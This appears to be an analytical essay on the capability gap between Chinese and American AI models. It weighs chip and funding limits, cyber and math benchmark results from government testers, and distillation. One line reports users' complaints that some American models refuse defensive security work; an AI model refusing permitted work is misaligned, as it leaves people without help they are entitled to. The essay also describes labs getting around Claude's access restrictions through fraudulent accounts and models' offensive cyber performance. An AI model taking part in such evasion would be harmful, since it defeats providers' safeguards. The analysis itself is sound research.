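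Neither company was obviously short of cash in 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left from their operations after investment (their free cash flow). Then more chips became available. Rhodium Group describes rising output from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2026 and easier access to Nvidia's H200. Rhodium Group puts Tencent's investment in the second quarter of 2026 at 59 billion yuan, and BOFIT puts it at 53 billion. Both figures are at least four times as much as in the bad quarter of 2025.

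ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* discusses an article by the Chinese publication Jinduan that calls the export controls an "excuse" and criticises internet companies for spending their profits on share buybacks and dividends. Buybacks are evidence against a shortage of money, since a company short of cash would not return it to shareholders. But Tencent may have had both money and access to chips, and expected poor returns on AI.

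Tencent's investment fell and then quadrupled, while Alibaba's kept growing. Suppose this pattern had a probability of 0.40 if Tencent lacked chips, 0.05 if it lacked money and 0.20 if it was reluctant to invest. These figures are invented, but their order is hard to dispute. The pattern would favour a shortage of chips over a shortage of money by eight to one, but over reluctance by only two to one, because a reluctant Tencent might also have changed its mind once competitors started investing heavily.

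Beijing, as well as Washington, was limiting Tencent's chip supply. In August 2025 The Information reported that China's internet regulator had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. The order came during the quarter in which Tencent's investment fell. It doesn't affect the comparison between chips and money, but it does make the separate effect of the American controls hard to measure in 2025.

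### Why money began to matter in 2026

Chinese investment grew so quickly in 2026 that cash became a second limit. Rhodium Group added up the plans of large internet, telecom and AI companies and expects Chinese investment in AI infrastructure to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, twice the 2025 figure, and $193 billion in 2027. It puts American data-center investment at around $800 billion, so the Chinese total for 2026 is about 17% of the American one.

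The spending has used up the cash left over in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was minus 16 billion yuan. Rhodium Group concludes that both financing and the shortage of chips limit new investment, and that further growth probably depends on the stock market. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and share sales, and have hardly begun to issue bonds for AI.

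Negative free cash flow doesn't by itself show that a company is out of money. The three companies invested 208 billion yuan in the half-year, so their operations must have covered about 192 billion (92%) of it. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter, which reduced its operating cash flow. Buyers often pay in advance to secure scarce supplies, so the prepayments may indicate tight chip supply. American companies faced similar pressure on cash. The free cash flow of five of them fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they raised $163 billion of debt in those six months to keep building.

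Companies that have barely used the bond market may still have room to borrow. Or they may have stayed away because lenders would have charged too much, which would be evidence of a shortage of money. The interest rates that Chinese AI companies are offered would distinguish the two explanations. Rhodium Group's three cash flow figures also leave out ByteDance, whose larger spending plans contribute more to the 2026 increase than any other company's. The finding that finance now matters is therefore least certain for ByteDance, the Chinese developer with the most compute.

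Figures for 2025 show how much investment a better chip supply could have allowed. UBS Securities estimated that leading Chinese internet companies would invest about $57 billion that year, a tenth of the American amount, according to Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. Big Chinese cloud companies were investing 50% of their operating cash flow, against 71% for American ones. If both sets of figures describe the same companies, the tenfold ratio has two parts:

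investment = operating cash flow × share of it invested

The American companies' operating cash flow was then about seven times that of the Chinese companies, and the share they invested was 1.4 times as high. If the Chinese companies had invested the same share as the American ones, they would have spent about $80 billion. If they had invested all their operating cash flow, they would have spent about $113 billion, a fifth of what the American companies spent. The Chinese companies had unspent cash in 2025, which supports the view that a shortage of chips or a reluctance to invest held them back. But that cash could have paid for at most a doubling of their spending, which is about what Rhodium Group expects for 2026. They need outside funding to spend much more than that, however many chips become available.

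### Chip prices inside China

If developers have money and chips are scarce, chips should cost more in China than in the United States. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese dealers were selling racks of eight Nvidia B200 chips for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the American price. American rules ban the sale of these chips to China. Smugglers have to pay middlemen and charge extra for the risk of arrest, so part of this premium would exist even if demand were weak. But the sales do show that some buyers had money and could not get the chips legally.

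Older chips, by contrast, were cheaper to rent in China. In September 2024 the same newspaper found that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. A general shortage of compute would have pushed Chinese rents up. The low price suggests that China had spare capacity in older chips, often in small installations, while developers competed for the newest ones. A count of all AI chips in China would not show this difference.

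A 50% premium is also too small to explain the capability gap. At that price, a given budget buys two-thirds as many chips. With the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, that reduction lowers a developer's score by 1.8 points, or about a month and a half of progress, whereas Kimi K3 trailed by about five months at launch. If Chinese developers could buy as many smuggled chips as they wanted at this premium, the chip controls would work like a tax, and most of the gap would have to come from smaller budgets or something else. The compute-constraint explanation therefore depends on a limit to quantity, such that a developer can't get another 50,000 advanced chips even at the premium.

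Moonshot's plans are some evidence of such a limit. The Information reported that the company was "flush" after the success of K3 and was planning a much larger K4, but needed more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the publication that Moonshot was looking for them. Three people said it had used Blackwell chips to train K3, which fits the traces that Will DePue found in the model's weights, so Moonshot could evidently get some banned chips. The most useful missing figure is the price quoted for a large order, because a premium that rises steeply with order size would point to a limit on quantity.

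### Liang Wenfeng's remark

In the best-known Chinese statement on the question, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. Liang also ran the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek, so the company didn't have to persuade outside investors. Few Chinese developers could have said the same. Liang also had the same motive as Lin Junyang to blame a lack of chips.

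The remark is plausible given DeepSeek's size at the time. Even if experiments cost many times more than the $5.6 million for V3's official training run, a successful hedge fund could pay for them. The same reasoning does not apply to current amounts of compute. The table shows the cost of one year of compute at $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is Denain and Wu's range for the similar H800.

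| Developer | H100-equivalents | Cost of renting them for a year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as Pilz and Khan project | 80,000 to 90,000 | $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | $16 billion to $31 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | $23 billion to $46 billion |

Venture capitalists put a total of $10 billion to $11 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026). That would not have covered the cost of renting Anthropic's compute for a year. No Chinese start-up could therefore have matched a leading American developer from venture funding alone, even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Over several years, though, a large company pays less if it buys its own chips, and a start-up can also raise money by selling shares to the public, as Zhipu and MiniMax did in January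 2026.

Liang and Rhodium Group disagree less than they seem to, because Liang was describing a small, well-funded company in 2024, while Rhodium Group was describing the whole industry in 2026, when it was trying to double its investment in a year. The evidence from Moonshot suggests that supply is still the first obstacle for a start-up that wants a few thousand more advanced chips. For a start-up that wants to match OpenAI, both chip supply and money are obstacles, and it would still lack most of the money it needs if the export controls were removed.

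### Whether chip limits deter investors

A supporter of the compute-constraint explanation can answer that the chip shortage causes the money shortage. Moonshot turned away subscribers in the same week that its annualised revenue had its largest one-day rise ever, so a lack of capacity cost it income that could have paid for more compute. ChinAI partly accepts the companies' "excuse" because unreliable chip supply makes it hard to plan data centers that take years to pay off. If this is right, lifting the controls would bring in money as well as chips, and the figures for Chinese funding understate what investors would provide without the controls.

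AI's share of all Chinese venture investment rose from 11.7% in 2023 to 20.5% in 2024, the opposite of what one would expect if American chip controls had frightened investors away. PitchBook's numbers imply that total venture investment fell from about $67 billion to roughly $50 billion over the same period, so investors were moving towards AI while they left other industries. The earlier fall in AI venture investment, from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, seems to fit the chip-control explanation better, since the first restrictions came in 2022. Foreign funds had also been a large part of Chinese technology finance before 2018, as ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* recounts, and the role of state money has grown since.

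Low returns are at least as good an explanation. Goldman Sachs notes that Chinese businesses and consumers rarely pay for software and that the number of people paying for chatbots was negligible. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* describes a "race to the bottom" on prices that limits what investors can earn even when AI proves useful. K3 added to the pressure, and Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) links its rapid adoption and aggressive pricing to a sell-off in Chinese AI stocks. A cheap and successful competitor worried investors even though it had just run out of capacity.

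Share prices could help show whether chip limits or price competition deters investors more. If chip limits do, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax should fall relative to the rest of the Hong Kong market when Washington tightens its rules and rise when it loosens them. If price competition matters more, the larger movements should follow price cuts and cheap new models. The rules of November 2026 and the launch of K3 give one date for each. An analyst would need more dates and would have to exclude any on which investors already expected the news. Zhipu and MiniMax also lose customers to Moonshot, so a fall after K3's launch could reflect lost market share rather than lower returns across the industry.

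## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 on hard tests: where the gap is widest

A shortage of chips or money should hurt Chinese models more on some kinds of task than on others, so results from individual tests can reveal more about the cause of the gap than one overall score.

If limited compute explains the gap, the gap should be wider on long tasks and on tasks where more computation per answer improves results. Models learn such tasks largely through RL, and longer attempts take more compute, so a developer with few chips would train on them least. The capital explanation implies nearly the same pattern.

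If distillation explains the gap, it should be wider where American models refuse to answer the public, because a developer cannot train on answers it never receives. It should also be wider on private tests, whose questions are less likely to resemble the copied material. However, tuning a model to public benchmarks would also widen the gap on private tests, even if the developer copied nothing. The talent explanation predicts no clear pattern, because weaker researchers would produce somewhat worse results everywhere.

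### The joint test of Kimi K3's cyber skills

Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the Arena's public leaderboard for building web pages, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Axios reports that it also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the Arena's general text ranking.

A week after K3's release, the British and American testing bodies published a much less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August. They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly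 20 hours. The average for the leading American models on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
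| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, in ten attempts | 1 | no figure | 6 or 7 for the best |

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts probably understate the American lead. The agencies switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them. The agencies also ran only a few tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

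The size of the ExploitBench gap depends heavily on which American models are compared. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed two weeks earlier, gives 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. In the later test, GLM-5.2 scored only three points higher, but the American leaders scored 19 points above Mythos Preview's earlier result, so the test probably included newer models or used a set-up that suited the American ones better. Adding K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the later test to GLM-5.2's earlier score puts K3 at about 29%, nine points behind Opus 4.8, which was released seven weeks before K3.

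Measured in months, K3's cyber gap looks similar to its lag on Epoch's general index, which was 4.4 to 5.3 months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026. K3 is better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April. American models therefore passed K3's level between those two dates, about 3.3 to 5.3 months before K3's release. The gap in points is wide because American models improved abruptly in April and no Chinese developer had matched that jump by the time K3 was released. UK AISI counts the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen in cyber capability.

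### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 Pro performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests changed the measured lag by about six months.

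CAISI's method is similar to Epoch's index, but it estimates a difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark and uses no slopes. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any question are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

Odds also make benchmarks of different difficulty easier to compare, because a gain of a few percentage points means more near 100% than near 50%. The last column of the table below divides GPT-5.5's odds by V4 Pro's. The table omits two other mathematics tests, on which both models scored at least 96%.

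| Benchmark | Subject | Availability | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School-level competition mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | Public | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Held out | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
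| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber challenges | Public | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |

The gap is widest on the cyber test and the two tests with unpublished questions, as the distillation explanation predicts. The most useful comparison is between the two software benchmarks, the public SWE-Bench Verified and the private PortBench, because American models answer ordinary programming requests. V4 Pro did much worse on PortBench, which suggests that its public score overstates its skill. But CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for PortBench, so PortBench's tasks may also be longer, in which case the compute-constraint explanation predicts the same result.

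GPT-5.5's strength also explains part of the pattern. V4 Pro's ratio against Opus 4.6 rises only from 1.3 on SWE-Bench Verified to 1.9 on PortBench and 1.8 on the cyber test. American models can also score lower on private tests.

Critics have several reasons to doubt the eight-month figure:

- **Secrecy.** Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. In its defence, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up.
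- **Weighting.** CAISI gives each of the five subjects equal weight, so the single cyber benchmark and the single puzzle benchmark supply 40% of the result. In simple averages, V4 Pro is 14 points behind GPT-5.5 if the nine benchmarks count equally and 20 points behind if the five subjects do. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.
- **Set-up.** A generic agent program and a fixed token budget may hold back a model that its developer tuned for other conditions. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, leaving out Zhipu's recommended prompt lowered the mathematics scores by 5% to 10%.

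A prompt effect of that size would not close the 34-point gap on PortBench. The weighting affects the estimate in months more, because V4 Pro did badly in both subjects that have only one benchmark. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested two months later, was about six months behind overall.

### Short and long cyber tasks

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyber tasks of very different lengths, which allows a more direct test of the compute-constraint explanation. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes 70 narrow tasks, some that a technical non-expert could do and others that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens.

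| Model | Lag on narrow tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months |

UK AISI measured the lag by finding earlier American models with similar results. V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier for cyber skills even at release. A shortage of compute for RL on long tasks can explain the difference between the two columns, but refusals by American models cannot easily explain it, because both columns concern attacks.

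UK AISI expressed these gaps in months, which matters because a weaker model falls further behind in raw success rates as tasks get longer, whatever made it weaker. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and fails at the first mistake. A model that succeeds at each step 93.1% of the time will finish 10% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 98.7% of the time will finish about 65%. These are roughly the completion rates of K3 and the best American models on The Last Ones. A difference of under six points per step becomes a difference of 55 points over the whole attack. The talent explanation also predicts this widening gap. Measuring the gap in months compares K3 with older American models, which removes most of the problem because their mistakes also add up over a long task.

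UK AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. A model may stop because it lacks the cyber skill for one step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. UK AISI also says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. Some critics say K3 uses many tokens and may have reached the 100-million-token limit before it had tried everything it could. Rerunning K3 with a larger limit would test this.

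The security company Irregular found a similar difference between short and long tasks in its tests of K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including attacks on browsers and computer memory. K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage scenarios, but it produced no verified solution in open-ended research on real targets. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mostly to lower reliability over long tasks rather than a lack of cybersecurity knowledge.

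The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, an American evaluation group that estimates the longest software task a model can finish with a 50% success rate. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to leading models from late 2024. The forum writer louismegatron pointed out in 2026 that METR's newer results included no Chinese models, so there was no comparable figure for DeepSeek V4 or K3.

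### Hard mathematics and long software projects

K3's widest gap is in mathematics, a subject in which American models answer the public freely. According to The Decoder, K3 solved about 39% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of expert-level problems, while some American models came close to 90%. Those models' odds of solving a problem are about 14 times K3's, compared with about seven times on ExploitBench. The lag in months is longer too, as scaling01 found that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath.

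This gap did not appear in CAISI's tests because the problems were easier. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 match American models on school competition mathematics, where nearly every strong model gets nearly everything right. Long reasoning helps on expert-level problems, so K3's poor result on them fits the compute-constraint explanation, but not the idea that the gap is widest where American models' outputs are unavailable.

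Long software projects produce the opposite result. DeepSWE consists of 113 requests for new features in open-source programs. Together AI (2026), which sells access to open models, reports that K3 completed 68.5% of its attempts and Claude Fable 5 completed 69.9%. *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark paper from June 2026, sets tasks that take hours and millions of tokens. Valletta Software's *Kimi K3 vs Claude Fable 5* gives Moonshot's own figures for that benchmark as 42 for K3, 40 for Opus 4.8 and 35 for Fable 5. On FrontierSWE, another software benchmark, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6.

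Moonshot and Together AI both benefit from a high score for K3, but K3 also did well on a more independent test. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, behind Fable 5, on a private test of long office tasks, 732 points above Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. Because the tasks are both long and private, the result counts against two predictions.

K3's results on DeepSWE show some of the unreliability that Irregular described. In four attempts at each task, K3 succeeded at least once on 101 tasks and Fable 5 on 100. But K3 succeeded all four times on only 45 tasks, compared with 58 for Fable 5.

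Extra attempts can make up for some of this unreliability. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

louismegatron uses this formula to argue that Chinese models can match American ones on long tasks by trying more than once. With a one-in-ten chance of completing The Last Ones, K3 would need ten attempts to reach 65%. The formula is too optimistic in practice, because a task that defeats a model once is likely to defeat it again. For DeepSWE it predicts that K3 will solve 90% of tasks within two attempts, but the measured figure is 82%. Even so, two attempts with K3 cost $9.30 and one with Fable 5 costs $13.41, so a user who can tell which attempt worked may get more from K3. A developer that is short of chips can offer this advantage only to as many customers as it can serve.

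### Whether blocked outputs explain the cyber weakness

US officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude's outputs. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 is strong at general work and weak at cyberattacks. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block those for advanced cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few advanced attacks.

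In support of this explanation, The Decoder notes that the agencies had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities. This shows that such answers are hard to obtain, but it doesn't favour this explanation over others, because switching off the safeguards would raise the American scores whatever the reason for K3's weakness.

There are at least two other possible explanations. Moonshot may have had too little compute for RL on long, difficult tasks, or it may have given cyber skills a low priority. Users quoted in thezvi's newsletter article *On Kimi K3* offered versions of both when they found K3 surprisingly poor at security work. Results from other subjects help to distinguish between all three explanations.

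| Test | Are American answers available? | K3's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mostly blocked | Far behind |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | Far behind |
| DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon | Yes | About level |
| Artificial Analysis' private office tasks | Yes | Second place |
| GeneBench-Pro (long problems in computational biology) | Fable 5 refused most requests | Ahead of Opus and GPT-5.5 |

FrontierMath is the biggest problem for the blocked-outputs explanation, because K3 is at least as far behind there even though no outputs are blocked. Thezvi reports that K3 exceeded expectations on GeneBench-Pro, a biology test, although Moonshot could have learned little from Fable 5 about the questions it refuses. This is a smaller problem for the explanation, because other American models did answer those questions and Moonshot might have used them instead.

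Zhipu's GLM-5.2 doesn't show the expected pattern either. CAISI put it about six months behind overall but only four on cyber tasks. Against Opus 4.8, its odds ratio was 2.3 on ExploitBench and 2.2 on PortBench, so refusals seem to have made little difference. Zhipu may have copied less than Moonshot, in which case its results are weak evidence about K3.

Chinese models' weakness in cyber tasks also predates K3. In late 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched GPT-5 in science and mathematics but scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on the cyber benchmark Cybench. Claude Opus 4 scored 46.9%, so a developer copying from Claude then would have gained little cyber skill even without any blocking.

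Too little RL compute explains the weak results on difficult mathematics and long cyberattacks, but not K3's success on long software projects. The low-priority explanation fits the software results better. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch announcement. Of these, 24 tested agents or vision and eight tested coding, but none tested cyber skills, biology or advanced mathematics. K3 was also among the best models at writing fast programs for AI chips, a skill Moonshot can use in its own research. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, likewise suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 around popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor.

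The list of benchmarks is imperfect evidence of Moonshot's priorities because companies also leave out tests on which their models do badly. The biology result also doesn't fit, since K3 did well there even though Moonshot left it out. A user whom thezvi quotes raises another difficulty, citing Anthropic's statement that Mythos was not trained specifically for cyber work and got its cyber skill from being good at code and mathematics. If that is right, K3's weaknesses in advanced mathematics and cyberattacks may have the same cause.

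Low priority and a compute shortage are also hard to distinguish as explanations, because a developer with few chips must choose which subjects to train its models on. Moonshot may have chosen coding and office work because customers pay for them, and neglected cyber tasks because it lacked the compute to train on everything. The compute shortage would then have caused the low priority.

Blocked outputs probably explain only a minor part of K3's cyber weakness. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and that a mathematics gap at least as wide as the cyber gap had a probability of 0.15 if blocked outputs were the main cause and 0.50 under each rival. Observing such a gap then lowers the probability of the blocked-outputs explanation from 33% to 13%. This doesn't show that Moonshot copied little, because copying could have raised K3's scores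 in mathematics and programming without determining where its weak points are.

### Equally long tasks in blocked and unblocked subjects

A decisive comparison would vary task length and the availability of answers from American models separately. Software flaws are suitable because the same flaw can supply two tasks: repairing it and building an attack that uses it. Evaluators could prepare short and long versions of each task, matched by how long they take human experts, and keep them all private.

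The first step would be to measure which tasks American models refuse. Users have complained that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse some defensive work as well, so a company that wants to copy their answers may not be able to get them for every repair task. CAISI has already used a suitable method. It gave publicly available versions of several models ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it.

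| Main cause of the cyber weakness | Gap on long tasks compared with short ones | Gap on attacks compared with repairs of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked outputs | About the same | Wider |
| Too little RL compute | Wider | About the same |
| Low priority | About the same | Wider |

The evaluators need to test a third subject because blocked outputs and low priority predict the same result on the first two. It should be a subject that American models discuss freely but Chinese developers have little commercial reason to train for, such as advanced mathematical proofs. A wide gap there at every task length would favour low priority, and a narrow one would favour blocked outputs. The evaluators should state the gaps in months, which requires running older American models on the same tasks.

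The test would have to be larger than ExploitBench. With 40 tasks of each kind and success rates near 50%, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so even a 30-point difference could be chance. With 200 tasks of each kind, the standard error falls to 7 points. Both figures treat the scores as independent, and giving every model the same tasks should reduce the error somewhat. UK AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, so 400 runs of that length would cost about $34,000 for each model of that price. Writing 400 tasks that each take an expert many hours would cost far more.

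Because K3's weights are open, a government institute could also give the model extra RL on cyber tasks in a secure setting and measure how quickly it improves. If a small amount of training closed most of the gap, a shortage of compute would be an unlikely cause, since Moonshot could have done that training itself. Slow improvement would suggest that the underlying model is weaker, in which case the size of its pretraining run would matter more than the subjects Moonshot chose for RL.

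The dates when American companies tightened their filters would provide evidence without any new tests. If blocked outputs matter, Chinese models trained after those dates should fall further behind in cyber tasks than in other subjects. UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026. If the filters became stricter over that period, the lag should have grown under the blocked-outputs explanation.

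## Copied methods or copied outputs: telling diffusion from distillation

Blocked outputs probably explain little of Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks, but Moonshot could still have copied American models' outputs heavily in subjects where they aren't blocked. It could also have learned its rivals' methods from papers, new hires or product announcements. Both routes let a developer catch up quickly and cheaply, so a short capability gap or a high capability residual is consistent with either.

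The two routes do differ in ways that outsiders can check.

| | Diffusion | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the follower needs | A paper, a new colleague or a sign that something works | Many answers from a particular model |
| Where it helps | Any subject the method suits | Subjects in which that model answers |
| Direction | Both ways | Mostly from stronger models to weaker ones |
| Traces | Similar designs and training methods | The other model's phrases, habits or name |
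| After access to the model ends | Continues | Stops once the follower has used what it collected |

### How quickly methods spread

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Alibaba did the same eight days after that. Google followed in December and Anthropic in February 2025. By then, DeepSeek had released the full R1. Nathan Lambert also notes in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) that DeepSeek was faster than many American companies.

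Distillation is unlikely to be the main reason for this speed. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so rivals could copy its answers but not the steps that led to them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through RL alone, without worked examples. DeepSeek had no OpenAI paper to follow, but it knew that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one showed it was possible. DeepSeek may also have been working on the idea before September.

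Followers may need less compute as well. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o. If that guess is right, DeepSeek used a tenth as much compute as OpenAI.

Published methods have sometimes taken longer to spread. Lambert traces one, Gated DeltaNet, from academic work in late 2024 to frontier models in mid-2026. It is a form of the fixed-size memory that most of K3's layers use. Moonshot developed its own version. Alibaba's newest Qwen models use related designs, as does Olmo Hybrid, from the American institute Ai2. The rest of K3's layers use DeepSeek's compression method, MLA, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

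Companies outside China have also adopted Chinese methods. In February 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, an RL method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The French company Mistral used a version of it to train its first reasoning model, released in June 2025.

These cases don't show that secret methods spread faster than published ones, because the comparison is unfair. A new memory design requires a new pretraining run, whereas a developer can add reasoning to an existing model. o1's gains were also so large that every rival had a reason to drop other work.

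A fairer test would compare methods of the same type and similar benefit. For each method, an analyst would record when the first model using it came out, whether its developer published the method, whether outsiders could query the model, and when a rival first used the method. If papers are the main channel, delays should be shorter for published methods. If distillation is the main channel, publication should matter little and delays should be shorter where outsiders could query the model. If delays have a standard deviation of about four months (an invented figure), the analyst would need about 28 methods in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-month difference at the 5% significance level.

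The test would detect copying by Chinese developers more reliably than copying by American ones. Chinese developers describe their models in detail, so an analyst can usually date their first use of a method. American companies rarely disclose their designs and could adopt a Chinese method without outsiders noticing. A list of dated cases would therefore overstate the Chinese share of the copying.

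### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by resellers. The counts of exchanges below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens through its exchanges, an average of about 7,700 per exchange. The table uses the same average for the other two companies.

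| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 100 billion | Coding agents and tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 26 billion | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.2 billion | Reasoning, grading and politically safe answers |

Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By that standard, MiniMax and Moonshot had plenty of material, while DeepSeek had too little to copy Claude's reasoning broadly. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers during RL, which can be useful with far fewer tokens.

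Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, these details matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company that wanted a particular model's outputs would likely do this, though ordinary customers also switch to new models.

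DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Innocent reasons for sending a rival's model thousands of requests, such as comparing it with one's own, don't explain either. Anthropic has not published the logs behind its attribution, and it campaigns for restrictions on these companies. If the attribution is right, all three companies collected Claude's answers, but that doesn't show how much their models improved as a result.

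The volumes offer a rough test of that. If collecting more answers produced better models, MiniMax should have done best of the three. But Lambert's July 2026 ranking of the developers of the eight best models did not include MiniMax. Moonshot was third, and Zhipu, which Anthropic had not accused in February, was fifth. This is some evidence that distillation was not the main influence on results, but Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own service. MiniMax may also have started from a weaker position.

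### Chinese documents and American government statements

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

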